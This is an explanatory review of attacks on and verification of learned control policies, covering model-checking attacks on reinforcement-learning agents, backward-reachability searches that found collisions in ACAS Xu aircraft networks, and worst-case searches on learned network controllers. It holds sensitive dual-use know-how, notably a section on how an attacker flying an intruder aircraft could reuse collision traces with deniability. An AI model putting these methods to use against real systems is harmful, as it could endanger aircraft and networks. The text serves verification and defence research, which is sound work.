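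### Property impact attacks

Gross and colleagues were the first to use this kind of model checking to attack learned policies. They developed two tools, a heuristic attack and an exact check.

The heuristic attack changes a single feature, meaning one number in the observation, such as the fuel level. To choose the feature, the method measures what they call its property impact:

1. COOL-MC builds the policy's normal Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability r of the chosen event.
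2. COOL-MC builds the chain again. This time, a one-step gradient attack shifts the feature by ε in every state that the policy reaches. Storm computes the new probability r_adv.
3. The property impact of the feature is |r − r_adv|.

The attacker repeats this for every feature and attacks the deployed policy through the one with the highest impact. The measure ignores direction, so a feature that makes the event less likely can also score highly, and an attacker would have to check the sign.

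The idea comes from a 2020 attack by Patrick Chan and colleagues, who used repeated runs to estimate how much tampering with each feature lowers the reward. Gross and colleagues replaced the reward with the probability of an event and the repeated runs with an exact calculation. On a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, both methods identified the same pixels along the chicken's path.

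The exact check considers every allowed value of the feature instead of only the one that the gradient suggests. All the features are whole numbers, so a budget of ε allows 2ε + 1 values, and COOL-MC can simply try each of them. Storm then computes the highest or lowest probability P\* that any such attack can achieve. The policy is (ε, α)-robust if

|P\* − P| ≤ α,

where P is the probability without an attack and α is the largest change that the user is willing to accept. The delivery robot has P = 0.1 and P\* = 0.65 for a crash, so it is robust only if α is at least 0.55. If the check fails, the table of maximising choices is the best possible attack on that feature.

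Trying every value is practical because the check covers one feature at a time. The taxi in the experiments observes about ten features. With a budget of 1 on all of them at once, each state would have 3^10, or 59,049, possible observations. A constraint solver would avoid this enumeration but would need the network's weights.

### Results on five small environments

The policies were networks with four layers and 512 neurons, trained with deep Q-learning, a standard method that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Besides Freeway, there were four environments:

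- **Taxi:** the agent drives two passengers to their destinations on a grid and can refuel at a station.
- **Collision avoidance:** the agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles.
- **Smart grid:** the agent balances renewable and conventional power production against demand.
- **Stock market:** the agent buys and sells stocks without going bankrupt.

The table gives the increase in the probability of each event. "Best possible" is the result of the exact check for the listed feature. The gradient baseline is the same one-step attack applied to the whole observation.

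| Event | Feature (ε) | Best possible | Property impact attack | Gradient baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives on forever with a passenger after one job | done (1) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives on forever without a passenger after one job | done (1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | fuel (2) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel | y position (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
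| Taxi runs out of fuel before finishing a job (two versions) | x position (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | obstacle's x position (1) | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | conventional production (1) | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | selling price (1) | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The clearest case for planning is the taxi that runs out of fuel with a passenger on board. This never happens without an attack, but an attacker can make it certain by misreporting the fuel level by at most 2 on a scale that goes up to 10. The heuristic attack raises the probability to only 0.25, and the gradient baseline leaves it at zero. Gross and colleagues point out that the taxi still has to make some correct decisions, because it must find the passenger and pick them up, just as the delivery robot has to reach K. An attack that disrupts every decision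 probably prevents this, while the exact strategy can leave the policy alone until the passenger is on board.

The heuristic isn't always worth the extra effort. The baseline equalled it in four of the nine tests, including one in which no attack was possible, and clearly beat it on collisions and blackouts. In those two tests, the baseline even exceeded the "best possible" value because it could alter the whole observation, while the exact check allowed changes to only one feature. These two results are therefore little evidence of which method works better when both can make the same changes.

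Some of the published starting probabilities also appear to be wrong. The results table lists 0.2 for a blackout without an attack, but adding the increase of 0.98 would give a probability above 1. The increases fit starting values of 0.02 for blackouts, and 0.01 rather than the listed 0.1 for collisions. This doesn't change the ranking of the attacks.

One row shows that no change of 1 to the "done" feature can make the taxi drive on forever without a passenger. This is proven for the model, but only for that feature.

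A change of 1 in the attack budget is enough to move an obstacle by a whole cell or flip a yes/no flag, whereas the same change is tiny for a pixel with 256 brightness levels. The results therefore show what an attacker can do with one badly wrong reading, and do not apply to the barely visible changes common in work on images.

The exact check took between 2 and 65 seconds on a laptop. It was faster than the heuristic in four of the nine tests, so an attacker has little reason to settle for the heuristic on models this small. The heuristic uses less memory because it builds only Markov chains. The exact check builds an MDP with all the attacker's options, so it runs out of memory sooner as the environment grows.

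The released version of COOL-MC offers a similar worst-case analysis as a standard option. For example, a developer or an attacker can use the same command to compute the highest probability that the taxi runs out of fuel if its fuel reading may be anything from 4 to 10.

Later work has used the tool mainly to verify and explain policies. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) examines policies that choose treatments for simulated intensive-care patients, each described by 47 features. Removing one feature from the policy's input lowered the probability of survival more than removing any other, and the same feature ranked as most important in 93.4 per cent of states. An attacker could use such a ranking to choose which feature to alter first, though the paper does not study attacks.

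### Training against one attack

Gross and colleagues also tried to fix the taxi's policy by training it for another 5,000 episodes while attacking the "done" feature. Before this training, an attacker could use that feature to trap the taxi in endless driving with a probability of 0.19. Afterward, the property impact was 0 for "done" and 1 for every other feature.

The repair closed one weak route but left the policy completely exposed through all the others. The experiment covers only one policy and one property, so it does not show how often this happens, but it does show why repeating only the original attack is a poor test of a repair. Computing the property impact of all features, which takes seconds to minutes on a model of this size, revealed the damage.

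Training of this kind has also failed in continuous control. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An ordinary policy earned a reward of about 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. After training with attacks in half of the steps, the policy largely lost the ability to hop, earning 174 without an attack and 42 under the strongest one.

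### The state-adversarial MDP

The theory behind these attacks predates the property impact attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the source of the total-reward formula in the previous section, introduced the state-adversarial MDP in 2020. This model is an ordinary MDP with the sets C(s) added.

The central result is that the best attack on a fixed policy is itself the solution of an ordinary MDP. The proof constructs this MDP from the attacker's point of view:

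- The states are the true states of the environment.
- The attacker's "action" in state s is the observation x to present.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σ_a π(a | x) · P(s, a, s′), so the policy becomes part of the environment.
- The attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and a large penalty rules out observations outside C(s).

Standard results about MDPs then apply to attacks: an optimal attack exists, it needs no randomness, and repeated updates like those Storm performs will find it. Gross and colleagues' exact check has the same structure but replaces the total reward with the probability of an event, so the attacker can target a particular failure instead of generally poor performance.

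A toy environment with three states and two actions shows how much an attacker can reduce a policy's reward. The best policy takes the right action in every state and earns a total of 100. An attacker who can show it a suitable wrong state makes every action wrong, and it earns 0. A policy that tosses a coin in every state earns 50 with or without the attack, because it ignores its observations.

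The defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. The attacker solves a standard problem against a fixed policy, while the defender has to choose a policy knowing that the attacker will respond to it. The 2020 paper proves that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. In its toy environment, the policy that protects two of the states perfectly gets no reward from the third.

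The paper also bounds the damage without solving for the best attack. The loss of reward is at most a constant times the largest change that the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while the total reward can never exceed 100 times that amount. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can barely change the policy's behaviour. For a deterministic policy, the bound is useless if the attacker can change the action in even one state. The exact calculation avoids this looseness, but it needs a model small enough to enumerate.

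### Attackers who learn their strategy

Most robots and video games have far too many states for an exact calculation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, kept the attacker's MDP but solved it approximately by training a second neural network to choose the false observations. The attacker needs to run the policy many times, for instance in a simulator, and observe the results, but doesn't need the policy's weights or a written model of the environment.

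In tests on simulated walking robots, earlier strong attacks made the robots stop, which left them with a small positive reward. The learned attack made them walk in the opposite direction and earn a large negative reward. This may not be the worst case, because training can miss better attack strategies.

The same paper gives an example in which the weakness lies in the plan rather than in a neural network. In a small grid world, an exact method computed the best policy and stored it as a table. The policy relies on exact position readings, so an attacker who could shift those readings by one cell kept it walking into a trap and away from its goal. A verifier that looks for irregularities in a network would find nothing wrong with such a policy.

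*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns multi-step attacks from recorded observations, actions and rewards, and uses a substitute policy when the target's weights are unavailable. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks that aim to cause safety violations and compares its own method with four others, including one that changes the policy's actions as much as possible. According to the paper, this last attack can disturb a policy strongly without being directed at safety. The same distinction separates the two columns in the delivery robot's table.

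### Several agents at once

A team of cooperating agents can also form a single Markov chain. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) combines the agents' actions into one joint action so that COOL-MC can treat the team as one policy. The paper tests small two-layer networks in three simulated settings: four machines that share manufacturing jobs, three trains on a small rail network, and a group of "dining philosophers" who have to share forks without starving.

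A gradient attack with a budget of 0.1 altered every agent's observations at every step. The probability that the machines would use up their budget rose from 0.004 to 0.1, and the probability that not all the trains would arrive rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The probability of two machines colliding over the same job rose only from 0.22 to 0.26. With three philosophers, the probability of failure rose from 0 to 1. The experiment did not compute the best attack, so the probabilities under attack are lower bounds on what an attacker could do.

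The study also tested denoisers, which are networks trained to remove tampering from an observation before the agent receives it. For the machines and trains, the denoisers restored every probability to its no-attack value. For the philosophers, they made failure certain even without an attack. The model checker found this because the chain included the denoisers as well as the agents.

### State explosion

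The number of states is the main limit on all exact methods. It multiplies with each added object or feature, because the addition can combine with every arrangement of the rest. An agent and two obstacles have 25³, or 15,625, possible arrangements on a 5 × 5 grid and a million on a 10 × 10 grid.

Fixing the policy often keeps the model small enough to check, because the policy visits only some of the states. The documentation of COOL-MC describes a collision-avoidance model with about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, which was too large for Storm on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. The chain of one trained policy had 100,000 states and 2.6 million transitions. COOL-MC built it in 96 seconds, and Storm checked it in less than 3 seconds. The reduction was greater for the manufacturing model in the multi-agent study, from 10.3 million states to fewer than 12,000, although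 building and checking the chain still took over two hours for some properties.

Tampering undoes part of this saving, because each additional action it can cause may lead to states that the policy would never have visited. Gross and Spieker's randomised policies give an idea of the effect, because they too can take several actions in a state. In their collision-avoidance model, a policy limited to its most likely actions reached 625 states, and the analysis took 1.5 seconds. With all its possible actions included, the policy reached all 15,625 states, and the analysis took 22 minutes.

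More agents make the problem worse. If each agent has two actions, n agents have 2ⁿ joint actions. The multi-agent study could handle at most 18 philosophers, because the model with 19 was too large to load.

Continuous quantities such as speed and distance don't fit into a finite list of states. A user has to either round them to a grid, which can hide failures between grid points, or use reachability analysis, which works with whole regions of states.

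### Errors in the environment model

A model checker computes exact probabilities for the model, but their accuracy for the real system depends on how well the model matches it. Board games and grid worlds have known rules, but for a real robot, someone has to estimate the chance of a crash on each route.

Some errors in the model matter less to the attacker than to the defender. Suppose going right at J actually causes a crash with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3. The best attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.65, but it is still the same attack. An error in the model's structure can be worse. If the route to the right leads to an empty yard instead of K, tampering at both junctions causes a crash with probability only 0.3, and the attacker would have done better to leave J alone. Replaying the strategy on the real system would reveal the mistake.

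One remedy is to give the checker ranges instead of exact probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Storm handles models with such ranges, called interval MDPs. If the crash probability on the right is between 0.2 and 0.4, the best attack on the delivery robot succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and a cautious defender would plan for 0.7.

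Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, study how inaccurate the sensors can become before a policy's expected reward falls below a chosen threshold. The policies receive only noisy observations of the true state and can have limited memory. The analysis allows every observation probability to deviate from its assumed value by up to δ. Increasing δ never improves the worst-case reward, so the algorithm can find the largest tolerable δ by bisection.

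The deviation can be of two kinds. A "sticky" deviation makes the sensor wrong in the same way throughout the run, as damage might. The other kind can change with the history of the run, as it would with an attacker who exploits the policy's memory. The changing deviation gives the attacker more power but is easier to analyse. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the time for the sticky version can grow exponentially. This is because an attacker who can change the deviation freely makes a separate choice at each point, whereas a fixed deviation links all the choices together. A defender who lacks the computing time for the harder calculation can get a safe estimate from the changing deviation, since a policy that tolerates a changing deviation of a given size also tolerates a fixed one of that size.

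The algorithms handled models with tens of thousands of states, including examples from robotics and medicine. These models are larger than those in most attack experiments with learned policies, but the policies were small controllers with a finite number of memory states. A neural network with memory would first have to be converted into such a controller, and any error in the conversion would weaken the guarantee.

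## Collisions found by backward reachability in an aircraft avoidance system

Reachability analysis can handle continuous quantities such as the positions and speeds of aircraft. It computes either every state a system can reach or, working backward, every state from which the system can reach a given one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used the backward kind on a set of small neural networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. They were trying to prove the networks safe, but they usually found a collision within a minute.

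### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Collision avoidance systems are the last layer of protection in the air, after flight planning and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of the newest international standard, ACAS X. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP and solved it in advance, working backwards from the moment of collision. This produced a large table that scores every manoeuvre in every situation, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and this section concerns the part of it that advises turns.

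The original ACAS Xu table would take up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out reduces it to about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in about 5 megabytes. These networks, which are the aircraft networks from the solver contest, are a research prototype, and the standardised system still uses a table.

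Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues a new advisory every second. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

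### Why checking single advisories is not enough

Most verification of these networks checks one advisory at a time. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the contest's 186 ACAS Xu tasks, which cover ten properties, four of them checked on all 45 networks and six on a single network each. One property requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

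Even if a network satisfies this property, its advisories can still lead to a collision. The turn may come too late or be too gentle, or the next advisory may reverse it. Each advisory also affects which network is used next and the geometry it receives as input. A verifier therefore has to analyse the closed loop, meaning the networks and the moving aircraft together over time, to determine whether the aircraft miss each other.

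Bak and Tran counted an encounter as a failure if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision. The encounter had to start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, where the networks are not yet active. The aircraft could fly at any speed in the networks' training range, which was 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the unmanned aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder.

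All the other assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft held their speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. These conditions are much easier than those a real system faces, and they rule out sensor noise and slow responses as causes of a failure.

### Working backwards from a collision

There are far fewer ways to end in a collision than ways to begin an encounter, so the search starts at the end:

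1. The method places the intruder at a fixed point flying due east, which loses nothing because the networks only receive relative positions. It then divides all possible near-collisions into cells. The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. That gave 4 positions, 11 speeds for the unmanned aircraft, 12 for the intruder and 240 headings. Each combination also needed 5 possible last advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 cells in all.
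2. For each cell, the method computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate stays constant during that second, so the motion is a linear map, x(t+1) = M·x(t), where x contains the positions and velocities of both aircraft and M depends only on the advisory. Inverting M gives the exact set of predecessors.
3. The step back assumed a particular advisory, so the method checks whether the networks would have given it. It rounds the predecessors to the grid and runs the network on each grid state, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. It discards every grid state where the network gives a different advisory.
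4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 from the states that remain. If none remain, the near-collisions in that cell cannot occur. If it reaches a grid state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a valid start to a near-collision.

The last second of one collision shows how the third step works. The aircraft end up 253.5 feet apart, with "strong right" as the last advisory. One second earlier, they were 1,299 feet apart and the advisory in force was "weak right". The network for "weak right" switches to "strong right" at that point, so the path passes the check and the search goes back another second.

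Rounding makes the third step possible because the network then receives only grid values, and the verifier can run the network on each one. As with COOL-MC, the size of the network hardly matters, but the method only suits policies with few inputs.

### From the rounded system to the original

A path found this way is a failure of the rounded system. To test the original, Bak and Tran took a starting point from the middle of the set the search had reached and replayed the encounter without rounding. If the replay produced no collision, they halved one of the grid's step sizes and searched again.

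The procedure provably ends by either finding a collision in the original system or proving the rounded system safe. It can find a collision because a real weakness usually covers a small region of starting states, not a single point. If all the starts in that region lead to the same sequence of advisories, the region maps to a patch of near-collisions with some volume. Once the grid is fine enough, a whole cell fits inside that patch, and any path traced back from the cell is a real path in the original system. Proving the rounded system safe doesn't guarantee that the original is safe, since it may still fail where rounding changes an advisory.

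The replay removes rounding errors but keeps the simplified physics. Bak and Tran did not test the encounters in real aircraft or in a more detailed flight simulator.

### Four collisions

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search with the first, coarse grid usually took less than a minute to find a path that also failed in the original system. Bak and Tran described four encounters in detail. The last two came from searches restricted to fast unmanned aircraft and to slow intruders.

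| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Final distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn comes too late | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309.3 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 253.5 |
| Fast unmanned aircraft | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 498.5 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 | under 500 |

In the first encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the unmanned aircraft is too slow to get away. A longer range might fix this, though the networks would probably need retraining. In the third encounter, the intruder comes only 1.5 feet inside the limit.

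The most worrying case is the tail chase, in which the intruder approaches from behind after the unmanned aircraft has already left its path and is moving further away. Based on the published starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 feet away if both aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the system orders a right turn when the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart and keeps ordering right turns for the next 54 seconds. The unmanned aircraft turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

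Regulators could miss a failure like this because they judge such systems by averages. The standard measure, the risk ratio, divides the probability of a near-collision with the system by the probability without it. A system can score well by preventing most collisions and still cause a few that would not have happened without it.

In the slow-intruder encounter, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing switches from −180 to +180 degrees. The geometry has barely changed, but one of the network's inputs has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this input jump the likely cause of the change in advisory.

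The analysis covered only the networks, not the original table. The faults may already have been in the table, or compressing it into networks may have introduced them.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow unmanned aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the analysis with the unmanned aircraft limited to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the method proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Extending the range down to 950 feet per second brought the failures back, including the third one in the table.

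An operator could rely on this proof only by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, which Bak and Tran suggest as a route to certification. Even then, the analysis could miss a collision because it checks for them only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

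Earlier closed-loop proofs covered much less. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues worked forwards from ten chosen encounters, each with a small uncertainty in starting position, and the aircraft stayed safe in all of them. One was a tail chase at speeds of 463 and 900 feet per second. The collision found later, at 114 and 1,100 feet per second, was also a tail chase, so proving one encounter safe does not show that others of the same type are safe.

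*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) covered more starting positions, but for HorizontalCAS, a simplified system with smaller networks and both speeds fixed. The analysis took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran proved the larger networks safe at the same two speeds in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most about two processor-hours, or roughly a hundredth of the earlier total. Their proof again covers only the rounded system, while the older method can also allow for sensor errors and delayed responses.

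### Comparison with random simulation

Bak and Tran also simulated encounters with random starting positions, headings and speeds, under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 17.07 near-collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07, or about seven in all 150 million runs.

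In level flight, about one simulation in 88,000 ended in failure, and running that many takes little computing power. An attacker who wants just any level-flight failure therefore doesn't need a verifier. The verifier is more useful for finding rare failures or failures under particular conditions. In level flight, the fastest unmanned aircraft in any simulated near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, while backward search found a case at 882. With changing altitude, the figures were 343 and 964.

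The comparison for slow intruders is less certain. Bak and Tran report that no intruder in a simulated level-flight collision was slower than 927.6 feet per second, compared with 390 in their own trace. But they also report a mean of 997.8 and a standard deviation of 147.5. With a maximum of 1,200, a standard deviation that large requires some intruders to be slower than 927.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

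Uniform random sampling is also the weakest baseline. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search that learns which disturbances lead to the most likely near-collisions. Its developers ran it on the US Federal Aviation Administration's prototypes of ACAS X and gave the results to the design team. Fuzzers, which generate many test cases and build on the most promising ones, also work on the ACAS Xu networks. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), a simplified fuzzer found 175 per cent more faults in these networks than the original MDPFuzz, and the methods seemed to find different faults. Neither paper compares its search with backward reachability, so it is unclear how many of Bak and Tran's extreme cases a good guided search would have found.

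### Later closed-loop analyses

No later study appears to have proved the original 45 networks safe or unsafe over a wider range of conditions. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a series of benchmarks of increasing difficulty. They judged the full version, which covers all speeds and starting positions, too hard for the tools of the time. They also simulated intruders that turn at a constant rate. With all other conditions drawn at random, near-collisions occurred in 0.0008 per cent of level-flight encounters with straight-flying intruders and in 0.04 to 0.06 per cent of those with turning ones. Assuming that intruders fly straight therefore misses most of the danger, even when their turns are not chosen to cause a collision.

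Much of the later work concerns VerticalCAS, a simpler open-source system that advises climbs and descents. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked its networks for encounters of any length with an intruder in level flight. They started from an existing proof of which advisories are safe in which states, then searched for states where a network gives an advisory not proven safe.

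VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. Excluding the network for "clear of conflict", two were safe, and the other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one example, the system tells the aircraft to climb, then reverses the advice, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. Unlike Bak and Tran's traces, a list of these regions gives an attacker every failure within the assumptions. However, normal flights might never reach some of the listed states, whereas the traces begin outside the system's range.

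Teuber and colleagues object that rounding the inputs means analysing only a substitute for the real system. The objection applies to the safety proof for fast aircraft but not to the four collisions, which Bak and Tran replayed without rounding.

The annual contest for closed-loop tools also uses VerticalCAS, with very small sets of starting states. In the 2025 edition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), the starting altitude varies by 4 feet and the encounter lasts ten steps. The tool CORA proved three of eight cases safe and found violations in the other five, each in less than 0.2 seconds.

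In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) instead correct the networks' errors. They compare each network with its table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. The networks are right at 97 per cent or more of the points, so the stored corrections take up little space. The combined system matches the table at every grid point, so it will also repeat any table advisory that turns an aircraft into an intruder's path. The work covers only the simplified systems, and the horizontal one fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

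### What an attacker flying the intruder could use

An attacker who controls the intruder aircraft changes the system's surroundings without tampering with its sensors. Each of Bak and Tran's traces specifies the intruder's starting position, heading and speed, after which it only has to fly straight. Finding a new trace requires the networks' weights, which are public for this prototype, but flying a known trace does not.

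The traces add little to what a fast attacker can already do. Sheikhi and Bak point out that an intruder that is faster than its target and keeps turning towards it can always cause a collision, and the intruder is the faster aircraft in all four published traces. The attacker might, however, gain deniability. In the tail chase, the intruder never turns towards its target, and flight records would show the unmanned aircraft turning into the intruder's path.

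Reproducing a trace would also be difficult. The target has to hold its speed and follow every advisory exactly for one to three minutes, and Bak and Tran don't report how much the starting conditions can vary before the aircraft miss each other. The intruder in the tail chase flies at about 1,200 kilometres per hour, which rules out most attackers. The slow-intruder encounter is more realistic because the aircraft fly at about 430 and 120 kilometres per hour.

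Knowing the underlying weakness may be more useful than having any single trace. An attacker who knows that the advisory can flip when the intruder passes directly behind the target can look for other encounters where this happens. The developer can use the same information to fix the defect, for example by giving the network the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, which don't jump when the intruder crosses that line. Publishing the traces is therefore a separate decision from publishing the defect.

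Retraining on known collisions helps, but it doesn't prevent all collisions. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), researchers used a fuzzer to find crashes in an ACAS Xu network, worked out the right manoeuvre for each by hand, and trained the network on the corrected examples. When they ran the fuzzer again, it found 55 crashes, 73 per cent fewer than before.

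## Worst-case conditions for learned network controllers

Shaping a policy's surroundings is easier on a computer network than in the air, because strangers share its links and servers all the time. Researchers have trained neural networks for several tasks there:

- **Video streaming:** A player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and picks a quality for each. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stalls. Pensieve bases the choice on recent download times, recent throughput and the amount of video left in the buffer.
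- **Congestion control:** Every sender has to decide how fast to send. Sending too fast fills queues and causes packet loss, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora and Sage decide from recent measurements such as delay and loss.
- **Load balancing and scheduling:** Park assigns each incoming job to one of ten servers. DeepRM decides which waiting job a computing cluster starts next.

The searches for failures described below all ran on emulated links, in simulators or inside a solver, and none of them on live traffic.

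### Attacks through shared conditions

Learned network controllers observe the network only through their own measurements. An attacker who sends bursts of traffic over the same link leaves less capacity for everyone else, which changes the victim's measurements without any tampering. A check for corrupted inputs does not detect this attack because the measurements are accurate. The attacker is limited by how much traffic they can send and when, not by the perturbation budget of earlier sections.

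*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) describes what attackers in different positions can do. An attacker who controls a single computer can send traffic from it. An attacker who has intercepted a link can also drop or delay other people's packets, even encrypted ones, and a network operator can do this anywhere in the network. In one case study, an attacker on the link manipulates packets to make the throughput of the congestion controller PCC swing up and down.

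Working through the link also guarantees that the controller's inputs are physically possible. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki point out in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) that a gradient attack on Sage's 69 inputs can combine heavy packet loss with readings from an uncongested link, a combination that no real queue would produce. However, an attacker working through the link can't set each reading separately.

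Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, used a trained adversary to compare the effects of distorted measurements and changing link bandwidth on real congestion controllers over an emulated link. When the adversary distorted one delay measurement by up to 50 per cent, two learned controllers lost 3 and 8 per cent of their bandwidth utilisation, and two hand-designed ones lost 10 and 15 per cent. When it varied the link's bandwidth, the learned controllers lost 7 and 12 per cent, and four hand-designed ones lost 17 to 30 per cent. Learned controllers are therefore not always weaker, but the two tested, Canopy and Orca, adjust a conventional algorithm rather than replace it, so the result may not hold for others.

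### Unrolling a controller over k steps

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, extended the solver approach from single decisions to sequences. Their tool, whiRL, takes a controller's network and a number of steps k, and searches for a run x₁, …, xₖ that satisfies

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and [B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)].

Each x is the controller's input at one step. I describes the allowed starting inputs, T describes which input can follow which, and B describes the bad states, such as one in which the controller doesn't slow down despite heavy packet loss. This technique is called bounded model checking. To encode the question for a solver, whiRL places k copies of the network side by side and adds constraints linking each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. Aurora has only 48 neurons, but checking ten steps requires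 a network of 480, which can take far longer to check.

Some requirements are that something good must eventually happen, for example that the controller speeds up if the link stays excellent. A violation of such a requirement is a loop in which the run returns to an earlier state without the good event happening, so it could repeat forever. Pensieve's inputs include a countdown of the remaining chunks, so its states never repeat, and whiRL searches for an unbroken series of bad decisions instead.

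whiRL avoids modelling individual packets. Its rules for Aurora say that each new input is the old one shifted by one place, with one new set of measurements added, and that the new sending rate follows from the controller's last decision. Otherwise the link can respond in any way that fits the scenario. A proof under such loose rules covers every real link, but a counterexample may be spurious.

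The table shows the results for Aurora and Pensieve.

| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Does not keep the same rate forever on an excellent link | No violation for k up to 10 |
| Aurora | Eventually speeds up on an excellent link | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Slows down at once when at least half the packets are lost | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Eventually slows down under such loss | No violation for k up to 8, no answer for 9 and 10 |
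| Pensieve | Does not stream a whole video at the lowest quality on a good link | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Does not keep choosing higher quality on a very poor link | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |

In the second Aurora violation, the controller keeps its sending rate when half or more of its packets are lost. An attacker who has intercepted the link could cause that loss by dropping packets. The violation on an excellent link, where Aurora slows step by step to its minimum rate and stays there, is less useful to an attacker. It happens while delays remain within 1 per cent of their minimum, and an attacker's extra traffic would tend to raise those delays.

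In the violations, Pensieve streams videos of 12 to 36 seconds and selects the lowest quality for every chunk after the first, even though each chunk downloads in less time than it takes to play. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the training reward penalized stalling so heavily that the policy became too conservative.

whiRL found that the DeepRM scheduler tries to start jobs when the processors and memory are already full, both with five small jobs waiting and with five large ones. Of two further requirements, one held and one failed, but the paper is inconsistent about which.

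These results apply to modified controllers. The solver could not handle Aurora's smooth activation functions, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic. They note that some of the original systems have safety checks that override the network.

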